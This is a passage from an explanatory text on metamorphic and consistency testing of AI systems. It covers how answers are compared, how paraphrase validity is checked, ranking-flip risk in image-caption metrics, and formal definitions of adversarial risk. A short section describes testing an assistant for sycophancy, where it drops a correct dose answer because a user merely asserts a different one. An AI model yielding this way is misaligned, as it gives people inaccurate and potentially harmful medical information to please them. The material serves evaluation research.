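The second pair, "1.5 g" and "1,500 mg", passes three of the five comparisons. A tester who compared text or bare numbers would report that the system had changed its answer, although a pharmacist would see no difference. The pharmacist would see a large difference between "2 g" and "15 g", but a tester who compared only correctness would count them as the same because both are wrong. Correctness agreement, the share of pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, uses this last comparison, while answer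 consistency needs one of the other four.

A stricter comparison can never give a higher consistency. If every pair that matches in text also matches in meaning, the share matching in text can't exceed the share matching in meaning. Two teams using different comparisons could correctly report 40% and 95% for the same system on the same cases, so a consistency figure is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison was used.

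Comparing values within a tolerance is not an equivalence relation because, like closeness in meaning, it fails the third condition. With a tolerance of 0.1 g, 1.40 counts as the same as 1.48, and 1.48 as the same as 1.56, but 1.40 and 1.56 are too far apart. This is not a problem with only two answers, but with ten variants of a question, the tester can't sort the answers into groups and has to compare each one with the answer to the original case. Rounding every answer to one decimal place would restore the third condition, but then 1.449 and 1.451 would count as different.

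Longer answers are harder to compare. For computer code, Zheng and colleagues suggest expecting functionally equivalent programs when only the wording of the request changes. Such programs do the same thing, even if their code looks entirely different. A tester can run both on a set of inputs, which can prove that they differ but not that they always agree. For prose, the tester needs a person or another language model to judge whether two answers mean the same. If a model is the judge, the comparison is worth repeating with the answers swapped, because a judge whose verdict depends on their order isn't applying an equivalence relation.

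### Answers that should change

When a change to the question should change the answer, the tester has to decide how different the new answer must be. Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SCORE* with questions about natural hazards in the United States. They generated 1,412 questions from templates, covering seven hazards and 40 professions. A typical question asks about the main vulnerabilities of a bridge system or a water treatment plant to a given hazard in a given place. The system under test retrieved five abstracts from a collection of about 600,000 climate-related records and used them to write its answer.

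Shomee and colleagues then altered each question in two ways. They paraphrased it, which should leave the answer much the same. They also replaced the hazard, the place or both, which should change the answer, because an engineer who asks about ice storms needs different advice from one who asks about wildfires.

The systems used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The average similarity between answers to the original and paraphrased questions was 0.86 to 0.89. Changing the hazard or place lowered the similarity noticeably, as it should, but Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's. Shomee and colleagues think Gemini tended to give generic advice that would suit many disasters. Their separate measure of specificity supports this, since both evaluator models gave GPT-4o's answers higher scores.

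How much the two differ is uncertain. Wizwand's benchmark-tracking page *RAG Question Answering on SCORE domain-specific hazard response dataset (test)* lists similarities after a change of hazard or place. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, they are equivalent to 0.60 for GPT-4o's answers and 0.87 for Gemini's. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as the evaluator, both are equivalent to 0.66. The 0.87 may be a copying error, because it equals Gemini's paraphrase score from the same evaluator. If it is correct, replacing the hazard or place had no more effect than rewording the question, which conflicts with the drop that Shomee and colleagues describe.

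A good system needs high similarity on the paraphrases and clearly lower similarity on the changed hazards. Neither test would be much use alone, because a system that gave the same general advice about every disaster would do very well on the paraphrases, and one that wrote something unrelated each time would do very well on the changed hazards.

It is harder to say how much lower the similarity should be. Some advice, such as installing backup power, suits both hurricanes and ice storms, so the ideal similarity is above zero. Shomee and colleagues set no threshold. They also don't explain how they calculate similarity, so a single value is hard to interpret.

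A changed answer may still be a bad one. Suppose a question switches from wildfires to ice storms and the system responds with advice about hurricanes. The test cannot detect this error because the answer did change, but a contrast set could. Golsefid's unanswerable questions are easier to score because the system should switch from answering to refusing or explaining what is wrong with the question.

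### Refusals, tools, final states and paths

Some systems take actions as well as write text. Suppose the clinic lets its assistant manage bookings, and a patient asks to move her appointment from 4 March to 11 March. A tester changes the format of both dates and runs the request again. The patient gets the right appointment both times, but the assistant takes different steps to book it.

| Property | Original request | Transformed request | Same? |
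|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | the assistant complies | the assistant complies | yes |
| Tools called | "move booking" | "cancel booking", "create booking" | no |
| Final state | one appointment, on 11 March | one appointment, on 11 March | yes |
| Path | checks 11 March, then moves the appointment | cancels 4 March, checks 11 March, then books it | no |

Each row uses a different *h*. If the clinic cares only about the calendar, the assistant passes. But in the second run the patient briefly had no appointment. She may have received an alarming cancellation message, and if 11 March had been full, she might have lost her old slot without getting a new one.

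Requiring the same path every time would also count harmless differences as failures, for instance if the assistant looked at the calendar twice. It seems better to compare final states and add a condition that each path must meet on its own, such as "the patient has an appointment at every moment". This allows any safe path and rules out the risky one.

A tester who compares tool calls has to decide how to treat their arguments, the details that the assistant passes to the tool. Suppose the tester had written 11 March 2026 as 11/03/2026, as a British patient might, and the assistant had read it as 3 November. The assistant could still call "move booking", so comparing only tool names would miss the error. Comparing arguments would catch it, provided the tester first converts all dates to one format. Comparing final states would also catch it. The tester has to reset the calendar before each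 run, or the second run will start with the appointment already moved. The comparison should also ignore details that always differ, such as the time of the last edit.

Tests of refusals need both invariance and a directional relation. If a patient asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, whether the assistant answers shouldn't depend on how polite or blunt the wording is. If the request changes to a dose that would harm someone else, the assistant should switch to refusing. An assistant that refused everything would pass a test that used only rewordings. The tester also has to decide how to classify partial answers, such as one that gives general advice but withholds the dose. With only two categories, "refuses" and "answers", a small change in such a reply could look like a complete reversal.

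Sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate, can also be a failure of invariance. Suppose the assistant correctly calculates a daily dose of 1.5 g. The tester asks again and adds, "I think it's 2 g." The opinion contains no new information about the tablets, so the answer should stay at 1.5 g.

The tester can't always write this opinion in advance. If the assistant had originally answered 2 g, the added sentence would agree with it and exert no pressure to change. The transformation then has to depend on the first output:

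> *R*( *f*(*x*), *f*( *T*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ) )

Zheng and colleagues' definition of metamorphic testing allows for this, since testers may use the outputs for the source inputs to construct the follow-up inputs.

A fair test of sycophancy must exclude opinions that come with good reasons. If the user adds that the tablets actually contain 750 mg, the assistant should change its answer. A user who gives only an opinion may still happen to be right and lead the assistant from a wrong answer to the correct one. This change violates invariance even though it improves accuracy. A tester measuring how easily users sway the assistant should count such cases, but report them separately from those in which the assistant abandoned a correct answer.

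Golsefid put similar pressure on four models by giving them conflicting instructions, and the accuracy of all four collapsed. However, the loss of accuracy doesn't show how often the models changed their answers.

### When a ranking should stay fixed

Sometimes the ranking that a system's outputs produce matters more than the individual outputs. Developers of image-captioning systems often use automatic metrics that score how well a caption fits an image without comparing it to a caption written by a person. If they want to know which of two captioning systems is better, adding 0.05 to every score would not affect their decision.

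In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested five image-text metrics, including the language model GPT-5 acting as a judge. Most of their images had one prominent object and a simple caption such as "There is a bed." They turned images upside down, rotated them by 10 degrees or moved the object to another part of the scene. They also added adjectives to captions, for example calling the same bed "American" or "African".

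To check that these changes shouldn't matter, they showed each of 480 pairs of versions to three annotators. In 97.3% of the pairs, a majority considered both versions acceptable, and in 96.6% a majority had no preference between them. But turning the image upside down raised the metrics' scores by about 6% to 8%, and moving the object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by about 7% to 9%. Blurring the image had a much smaller effect, so a loss of image quality probably doesn't explain these shifts. CLIPScore, a metric that compares numerical representations of the image and caption, scored captions with "African" about 7% lower than neutral ones, and captions with "American" about 1% higher.

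All five metrics would therefore fail an invariance test on the scores, but the ranking of two systems could still stay the same. Suppose system A's caption scores 0.607 and system B's scores 0.600. If turning the image upside down adds 0.042 to both scores, A stays ahead. If it adds 0.040 to A's score and 0.050 to B's, B overtakes A, 0.650 to 0.647.

Agarwal and colleagues define the risk of a ranking flip as the probability that a transformation reverses the order. If *S*<sub>A</sub>(*x*, *t*) and *S*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *t*) are the two systems' scores on image *x* after transformation *t*, the gap between them is

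> Δ(*x*, *t*) = *S*<sub>A</sub>(*x*, *t*) − *S*<sub>B</sub>(*x*, *t*)

and, with "id" for the unchanged image, the risk is

> RRF = Pr[ sign Δ(*x*, *t*) ≠ sign Δ(*x*, id) ]

They estimated the risk by simulation, without using real pairs of captioning systems. They started with a gap of *d* = 0.007 between two imaginary systems, drew two score shifts at random from those they had measured, and gave one to each system. The order flips if the system behind gains more than *d* on the leader:

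> RRF(*d*) = Pr[ δ′ − δ > *d* ]

Here δ is the leader's shift and δ′ is the other system's. The table gives the results in percent.

| Change | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC | FLEUR | GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 36 | 37 | 27 | 25 | 23 |
| Image upside down | 28 | 29 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Image rotated | 18 | 19 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Cultural adjective | 16 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Economic adjective | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

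These rates are high, given that they can't exceed 50%. Both shifts come from the same distribution, so the trailing system is no more likely than the leader to get the larger one, and it would pull ahead at most half the time even with no gap to overcome.

The rankings of real systems would probably flip less often. The simulation draws the two shifts independently, but two real systems would describe the same image, and moving an object is likely to affect both scores in similar ways. If each shift has variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the difference δ′ − δ has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, this variance would be half as large as in the simulation, where ρ = 0. At ρ = 1, no ranking would flip if the shifts also had equal averages.

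Agarwal and colleagues also treat the rates as a risk to leaderboards, which rank systems by their average scores over many images. Each simulated flip concerns a single image, however, and many flips would cancel out in an average. The results are good evidence that these metrics can be unreliable for choosing between two similar captions of one image, but weaker evidence that a leaderboard would change.

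The researchers also tried a correction. For each image and caption, they measured how much the score typically moved under each family of changes, and subtracted a weighted sum of those movements from the score. In the simulation, CLIPScore's flip rate after the object was moved fell to 15% with the correction, down from 36% without it. The correction changed how often CLIPScore preferred the same caption as people did by less than one percentage point in each of three existing collections of human judgements, from 68.0% to 67.2%, from 70.4% to 70.3% and from 64.5% to 65.4%.

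## Checking that the correct answer survives the transformation

A single paraphrase can change the correct label. If "has been getting worse" becomes "was getting worse" in the patient's message, the new wording could mean that the tightness has eased. An assistant that labels the original urgent and the paraphrase not urgent may be right both times, but a consistency score counts the pair as a failure.

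Every consistency score rests on an assumption about the correct answers. If *c*(*x*) is the correct answer to *x*, the assumption is

> *c*( *T*(*x*) ) = *c*(*x*)

A pair that meets this condition is valid. The table shows what happens when a pair does not.

| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| System's answer stays the same | counts as robust, rightly | counts as robust, although the system ignored the change |
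| System's answer changes | counts as fragile, rightly | counts as fragile, although the system may be right both times |

The transformation must preserve the correct answer, but it can change other parts of the meaning. "I fainted this morning" gives less information than "I fainted twice this morning", but if the task is to judge urgency, the correct answer for both is "urgent". Conversely, putting a sentence in capitals keeps its meaning but changes the correct answer to the question "Which words here start with a capital letter?"

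Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication: if one input is a paraphrase of the other, the outputs should match. If the rewrite isn't a paraphrase, the outputs don't have to match. Cho et al. contrast this with testing a program that squares numbers, which should return the same value for *x* and −*x*. A tester can negate a number exactly, so a violation always means a bug. Nobody can paraphrase a sentence with the same certainty, so a violation may mean only that the paraphrase was wrong.

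### Changes that are safe by construction

For some transformations, such as reordering options that don't refer to one another, the tester can prove in advance that the correct answer survives. The proof covers every case, so nobody has to read the transformed cases.

The proof fails on inputs that whoever wrote the rule didn't foresee. Extra spaces are harmless in a patient's message, but in Python code the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program. Dropping apostrophes turns "we're" into "were". Tran's catalogue has a transformation that deletes common words but keeps words of negation, logic and questioning, because deleting "not" would reverse a sentence's meaning.

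Random misspelling does not guarantee that the correct answer survives. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. They blame the transformation for cases like this because it changed the question too much.

A rule that is safe for one task may also be unsafe for another, as with the star ratings for film reviews. Attaching conditions to each rule partly remedies this. The tool that Cho, Ruberto and Terragni describe in *LLMORPH* (2026) can check inputs and outputs against such conditions and mark any pair that fails them as invalid.

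The way a free paraphrase is produced doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o-mini to reword medical exam questions without changing any negation, number, dose or statement of timing. That instruction probably prevents many errors, but a model can fail to follow it, so a person or a program has to check each paraphrase.

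### Two-way entailment

A quick check is to compare the embeddings of the original and transformed texts, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's content. Alkaeed and colleagues consider this inadequate for medicine. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score because they share a topic and most of their words.

They instead use entailment models, which take two texts and estimate the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The check has to run in both directions. "My chest has been tight since 4 March and it is getting worse" entails "My chest is tight", so a one-way check would accept the second sentence as a paraphrase even though it omits when the tightness began and that it is getting worse. Checking the reverse direction catches the omission, because the second sentence does not entail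 the first.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, combine the two directions by taking the lower probability:

> score(*x*, *x*′) = min { P(*x* entails *x*′), P(*x*′ entails *x*) }

They accept a rewrite if its score exceeds 0.08. Alkaeed and colleagues require a score of at least 0.85 in both directions, a low probability of contradiction, and agreement between two of three entailment models. Both teams could truthfully say their rewrites "passed two-way entailment", so the phrase means little without the threshold.

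A threshold of 0.08 lets some doubtful rewrites through. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The rewrite scores 0.65 and also passes their test for natural wording. Yet labelling the first review positive and the second negative would hardly be a mistake.

Chen and Besenk also compared the filter with human judgement. They asked people whether each rewrite kept the original label, and took the majority view.

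| | People: label kept | People: label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 179 | 10 |
| Filter rejected | 66 | 42 |

Of the 189 accepted rewrites, 94.7% were valid, compared with 82% of all 297. The filter caught 42 of the 52 bad rewrites, but it also rejected 66 of the 245 good ones, more than a quarter. Chen and Besenk accept this loss because they care more about avoiding false alarms. However, the filter may tend to reject bolder rewording, which would leave the tester with milder rewrites and make the system look more robust than it is.

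The filters had a large effect on the measured failure rate. In one test, Chen and Besenk deleted the word that had most influenced a small classifier of film reviews. This changed the classifier's label 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the deletions both changed the label and passed the two filters. Deleting the word "superb" can easily remove the only opinion in a sentence, so many of the original failures were surely invalid. But the true rate is probably above 1.71%. Across all their tests of this kind of deletion, people judged that 74% of the results kept the correct label but only 44% read naturally, so the filters must have removed many rewrites that were clumsy but still had the correct label.

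### A language model as judge

A tester can also ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. Tran did this for 313 pairs of original and transformed texts, using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and sampling three verdicts per pair.

| Group of transformations | Share judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Formatting | 1.00 |
| Normalisation (such as quotation marks and abbreviations) | 1.00 |
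| Padding | 1.00 |
| Word-level changes | 0.74 |
| Mean of all transformations meant to keep the meaning | 0.67 |
| Mean of controls that change the content | 0.15 |

The gap between 0.67 and 0.15 shows that the judge can tell the two groups apart. The check also uncovered two bugs in Tran's tool. But a mean of 0.67 doesn't show that a third of the supposedly harmless transformations are harmful, because the judge makes mistakes too. If *v* is the true share of valid pairs, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a valid pair and *b* the chance that it accepts an invalid one, the measured rate is

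> *r* = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*

A rate of 0.74 could mean that 26% of the word-level changes altered the meaning and the judge was always right (*v* = 0.74, *a* = 1, *b* = 0). It could also mean that every change was harmless and the judge wrongly rejected 26% of them (*v* = 1, *a* = 0.74). The tester can only find out which is true by having people read some of the rejected pairs.

Tran has good reasons to attribute some of the low rates to the judge. Reordering the properties of a JSON Schema doesn't change which outputs it allows, but a judge that evaluates the meaning of a text may classify the reordered schema as different. Transformations that replace letters with lookalikes also score low, although a person can still read the result.

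The judge can also wrongly accept a rewrite that changes the meaning. One rewrite of "What is the capital of France" begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked it as having the same meaning. Tran prints only the beginning of the rewrite, but it's hard to think of an ending that would make "Paris" the right answer.

All 313 pairs also come from only six source texts, one or two of them in JSON. The rates are useful as a trial of the method, but a clinic couldn't rely on them for its own patients' messages.

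Alkaeed and colleagues used language models as an additional filter after entailment. They started with 200 exam questions and ten rewrites of each, and 1,776 of the 2,000 rewrites passed the entailment check. Two language models then rejected 23 of these. A clinician who couldn't see the models' verdicts read all 1,776 and rejected 15, which left 1,761. The totals imply that the models had also rejected all 15, plus eight that the clinician considered sound and reinstated.

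The agreement is high partly because the stages weren't independent. Alkaeed and colleagues chose the entailment threshold of 0.85 by checking how many rewrites the same language models accepted at different thresholds, so some of the later agreement follows from that choice. The clinician also read only rewrites that had passed the entailment check. If that check discarded good rewrites as often as Chen and Besenk's did, many of the 224 missing rewrites were probably fine.

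### Human annotators

Automatic checks are usually compared with human judgements, but people disagree with each other. Chen and Besenk collected 818 judgements from online workers, after discarding submissions from those who failed an attention check. The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the filter's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the workers.

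Expertise helps with medical questions, but expert review is slow. Alkaeed and colleagues' audit took one clinician three weeks, and with only one reader, we can't measure how often a second would have disagreed.

Chen and Besenk showed annotators the task and the original label, and asked whether the label still applied. This is the right question for a consistency score, because an annotator asked only whether two texts "mean the same" might reject a harmless loss of detail. Annotators can also overlook a single changed word in a long text, so it helps to highlight the differences, as Cho and colleagues did for their reviewers.

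### Whether the text changed at all

A rewrite that is identical to the original passes all of these checks, and a system will normally give it the same answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 "paraphrases" are exact copies, and the system changes its answer on 10% of the other 800. The measured inconsistency is 8%, and it would be lower still if the paraphrasing model produced more copies.

Edit distance catches rewrites that merely copy the original. It is roughly the share of characters that a program has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The median in Tran's tests was 0.13 for changes to characters and as high as 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the judge wasn't just approving copies. Alkaeed and colleagues told their model to leave a question unchanged if it couldn't reword it safely, which makes copies more likely. They therefore compared overlapping three-part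 sequences in the texts and asked for a new version, up to three times, when a rewrite was too similar to the original or to an earlier rewrite.

Tran chose edit distance over embeddings because a second check should add information that the judge lacks. Embedding similarity correlated more strongly with the judge's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57) than edit distance did (−0.37). Tran calls edit distance "nearly orthogonal" to the verdicts, but this overstates their independence, since the judge tended to reject larger edits. Edit distance also provides no evidence that the answer survived.

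### False alarms in a study of 36 relations

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 relations. They implemented 36 and applied them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. They tested the models on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. This produced 561,267 test groups, each containing an original case and the transformed cases the relation required.

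On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of the groups. The rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations, and across tasks from 12% for answering questions to 32% for naming relations. Using the datasets' answer keys, Cho and colleagues also found that the method missed errors in about 27% of the groups, where the models satisfied the relation although the original answer was wrong.

They then read 967 of the violations, three for each combination of model, task and relation where possible. Only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the transformation, which had changed the input too much when the answer was supposed to stay the same, or too little when it was supposed to change. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the answers, which failed to recognise, for example, that "unknown" was equivalent to a longer statement that the answer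 was not known, or that Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

*LLMORPH* reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. The share was between 0% and 57% in earlier metamorphic tests of language software, so language models don't seem to have made the problem much worse.

A rough estimate of the true failure rate is 62% of 18%, or about 11%. It is rough because the 967 violations give equal weight to relations that the models violated often and relations that they rarely violated.

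Repeating the tests doesn't remove false alarms caused by a bad transformation. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 violating groups nine more times. Among the violations they had read, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of these false alarms. If the rewrite has a different correct answer from the original, a good system will answer the two differently in every run. A tester who kept only the violations that recur would therefore throw out many real faults and keep a larger share of these false alarms.

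### How invalid pairs distort a score

In an invented example, a clinic compares two assistants on the same 1,000 pairs of messages. The tester doesn't know that 100 of the rewrites changed the correct label.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes in the 900 valid pairs | 45 (5%) | 90 (10%) |
| Label changes in the 100 invalid pairs | 80 (80%) | 10 (10%) |
| Label changes in all 1,000 pairs | 125 (12.5%) | 100 (10%) |

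The clinic would choose B because it appears more consistent, even though B changes its label twice as often as A on the valid pairs. On the invalid pairs, B usually keeps its label although the correct answer has changed. These pairs are only 10% of the total but account for 64% of A's apparent failures (80 of 125).

In general, if *v* is the share of valid pairs, and *d*<sub>v</sub> and *d*<sub>i</sub> are the rates at which the system changes its answer on valid and invalid pairs, the measured inconsistency is

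> *I* = *v* × *d*<sub>v</sub> + (1 − *v*) × *d*<sub>i</sub>

If people read a random sample of the violations and find that a share φ are false alarms caused by invalid pairs, the tester can work back to the rate that matters:

> *d*<sub>v</sub> = *I* × (1 − φ) / *v*

For A, this gives 0.125 × 0.36 / 0.9, or 5%. The tester needs *v* as well as φ, and has to estimate *v* by reading a sample of all pairs, including those in which the answer stayed the same. Someone who read only the violations would miss the 90 invalid pairs on which B kept its old label.

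Invalid pairs inflate the measured inconsistency by the largest proportion for the most consistent systems. Suppose a filter leaves 5% of the pairs invalid, about as many as Chen and Besenk's did, and a system changes its answer on 2% of the valid pairs and 80% of the invalid ones. The measured inconsistency is 5.9%, nearly three times the true rate. A supplier can't use such pairs to test a claim of 99% consistency, since the invalid ones alone would produce 4% inconsistency.

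### When the answer should have changed

Researchers studying image classifiers have investigated the opposite error. Much of their work on robustness assumed that an image keeps its class if it changes by less than some small distance. A classifier could then earn a high robustness score by giving the same answer for every image within that distance of the original.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that classifiers were too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too insensitive to relevant ones. The researchers could alter the part of almost any image that determined its class without changing the network's internal activity. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Jacobsen, Behrmann and other colleagues, tested whether this could happen within the small distances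 that robustness tests allowed.

They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that people considered close to solved. They altered an 8, for example, by first searching the training images for a different digit that looked as much like the 8 as possible after rotating, shifting and stretching. They then changed the 8 to resemble that digit. One method changed a few pixels a lot (about 26 of 784 on average), and the other changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

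Forty people looked at a mixture of original and altered digits. Everyone labelled 98 of the 100 originals correctly. In the table, an altered image counts as agreed if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave the same answer.

| What people saw in 100 altered images | A few pixels changed a lot | Every pixel changed by at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A new digit | 48 | 14 |
| The original digit | 34 | 74 |
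| No agreement | 18 | 12 |

If we instead count the most common answer for each image, people saw a different digit in 55% and 21% of the images. On the 21 images altered by the second method, the classifiers almost always kept the original answer. One classifier got a single image right, and the others got every image wrong. Scoring the classifiers against the original digits would have counted these errors as evidence of robustness.

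Jacobsen and colleagues give fairly thin evidence for their conclusion that training a classifier to resist small changes can make this error worse. The ordinary classifier, which had no such training, also got all 21 images wrong. On the 55 images altered by the first method, it agreed with people 54% of the time, while a classifier designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed 38% of the time, a difference of about nine images. Another robust classifier did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 58%.

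Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against one kind of error reduce accuracy on the other. They also attacked classifiers with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size could alter the answer. The proofs held, but people saw a different class in some of the changed images, so the guaranteed answer was wrong for those images.

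Language models can make the same mistake. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. One transformation deleted another 10% of the problem's words at each of ten steps. The models still solved the problem 85% of the time on average, as long as it kept its name. Another transformation swapped a decisive word, an edit like changing "at most" to "at least", which made the old solution incorrect. The models adapted their solution only 54% of the time.

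Replacing the problem's name with a neutral word lowered the pass rates by 15 to 21 percentage points, apparently because the models had recognised many of the problems by name and recalled the usual task. This also casts doubt on the 85%, because a model that solves a problem with most of its words removed can't be working from the words that remain. Cho and colleagues read their models' answers and similarly found some that were suspiciously good given how badly the transformation had garbled the question, probably because the models had seen the original in training.

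## Three standards for judging the transformed answer

When the assistant labels a transformed message "not urgent", a tester can compare that label with the assistant's label for the original message, the correct label for the original, or the correct label for the transformed message. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) found that researchers on adversarial attacks had used all three comparisons to define the same terms, and gave each comparison a separate name. In the table, *h* is the whole system (*f* in the general form), *x*′ is a transformed case, and *c* gives the correct answer.

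| Standard | Failure | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*) | the system changed its answer |
| Corrupted instance | *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*) | the new answer is wrong for the original case |
| Error region | *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′) | the new answer is wrong for the transformed case |

The name "corrupted instance" comes from situations in which the system receives only a damaged version of a case and has to give the right answer for the undamaged one. The error region is the set of inputs the system gets wrong, so a transformation causes a failure if it moves the case into that set.

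Each standard defines a risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn case can be made to fail. Let *B*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) be the set of inputs that differ from *x* by at most *r*, for instance in at most *r* characters. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one".

> Risk<sub>PC</sub> = Pr[ ∃ *x*′ in *B*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) with *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*) ]
>
> Risk<sub>CI</sub> = Pr[ ∃ *x*′ in *B*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) with *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*) ]
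>
> Risk<sub>ER</sub> = Pr[ ∃ *x*′ in *B*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) with *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′) ]

The prediction-change risk is the share of cases *x* that have at least one version in *B*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) on which the system changes its answer. The corrupted-instance risk is the share with a version on which the system's answer differs from the correct answer to the original. The error-region risk is the share with a version on which the system's answer differs from the correct answer to that version. If *r* is 0, no change is allowed, so the prediction-change risk is 0 for every system and the other two equal the ordinary error rate. For a family of named transformations, *B*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) becomes the set of versions that the family can produce from *x*.

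All three formulas describe the worst case. If one version in a thousand makes the assistant fail, the message counts fully as a failure. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) draws the version at random instead, so the same message would count as a thousandth of a failure. Either approach can use any of the three standards.

### When the three standards agree

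The standards differ only in what they compare *h*(*x*′) with, so they agree whenever those reference answers are equal. Two conditions are enough:

- The system was right at first: *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*).
- The correct answer stays the same: *c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*) for every *x*′ within reach. Diochnos and colleagues call this "truth proximity". It is the condition for a valid pair, applied to every version that the tester might use.

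If the system's original answer was correct, prediction change and corrupted instance compare the new answer with the same answer. If truth proximity holds, corrupted instance and error region also compare the new answer with the same answer. If both conditions hold for every case, all three formulas describe the same event, so the three risks are equal.

The next table covers every possibility for a message whose correct label is "urgent" before the change.

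| Correct label after the change | Assistant's label before | Assistant's label after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | urgent | urgent | pass | pass | pass |
| urgent | urgent | not urgent | fail | fail | fail |
| urgent | not urgent | urgent | fail | pass | pass |
| urgent | not urgent | not urgent | pass | fail | fail |
| not urgent | urgent | urgent | pass | pass | fail |
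| not urgent | urgent | not urgent | fail | fail | pass |
| not urgent | not urgent | urgent | fail | pass | fail |
| not urgent | not urgent | not urgent | pass | fail | pass |

Suppose the correct label stays "urgent" but the assistant was wrong on the original message. Prediction change then wrongly counts it as a failure if the assistant corrects its mistake on the transformed message, and as a success if it repeats the mistake. Wang and colleagues object that a network can satisfy this standard by always making the same incorrect prediction. The other two standards don't have this problem because they ignore the assistant's first answer.

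If the assistant was right at first but the change makes the message no longer urgent, the pair is invalid, and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance standards both give the wrong result. The models in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* that kept their old solution after a decisive word had changed would pass both.

If neither condition holds, prediction change and error region agree again, but only because, with two labels, the assistant's wrong first label is the one that becomes correct. With a third label, such as "routine", the agreement would disappear.

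How often the conditions fail limits how far the risks can differ. Prediction change and corrupted instance can disagree only on cases the system got wrong before the transformation, so their risks differ by at most the original error rate. Corrupted instance and error region can disagree only on cases whose correct answer changes for some version within reach. If the corrupted-instance risk is 8% and 5% of messages have a version within reach with a different correct answer, the error-region risk must be between 3% and 13%.

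### A perfect classifier that counts as fragile

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which truth proximity fails almost everywhere. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into narrow stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A transformation may move a number by up to ε, so nearly every number can be moved to one with the opposite correct label.

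They compare a perfect classifier with one that answers "positive" to everything. The first two rows below are their results, and the others follow from the definitions.

| | Perfect classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 0% | 50% |
| Corrupted-instance risk | 100% | 50% |
| Prediction-change risk | 100% | 0% |
| Error-region risk | 0% | 100% |

The perfect classifier correctly changes its answer when the number crosses into another stripe. Under the prediction-change standard, this makes it look as fragile as a classifier can be, while the useless classifier looks perfectly robust. The corrupted-instance standard is slightly fairer to the perfect classifier but still ranks it second.

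*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers permitted changes large enough to reach every possible input. In that case, a classifier that always gives the same answer has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the correct rule has the lowest error-region risk.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) attributes several researchers' conclusion that accuracy and robustness must conflict to the usual definition of adversarial risk. It counts a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the original and changed inputs the same class, and the system agrees with the reference on the original but not on the changed input. The paper proves that if the reference is the best possible classifier, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial risk under this definition leads to a best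 possible classifier, so the conflict disappears. It also proves that the usual definition does no harm under a "margin condition", which requires that there be zero probability of the correct label changing within distance ε of a case. This condition is truth proximity stated as a probability. The proofs allow the classifier to be any function, which no real training method can guarantee, and Suggala and colleagues still see a need for training against attacks.

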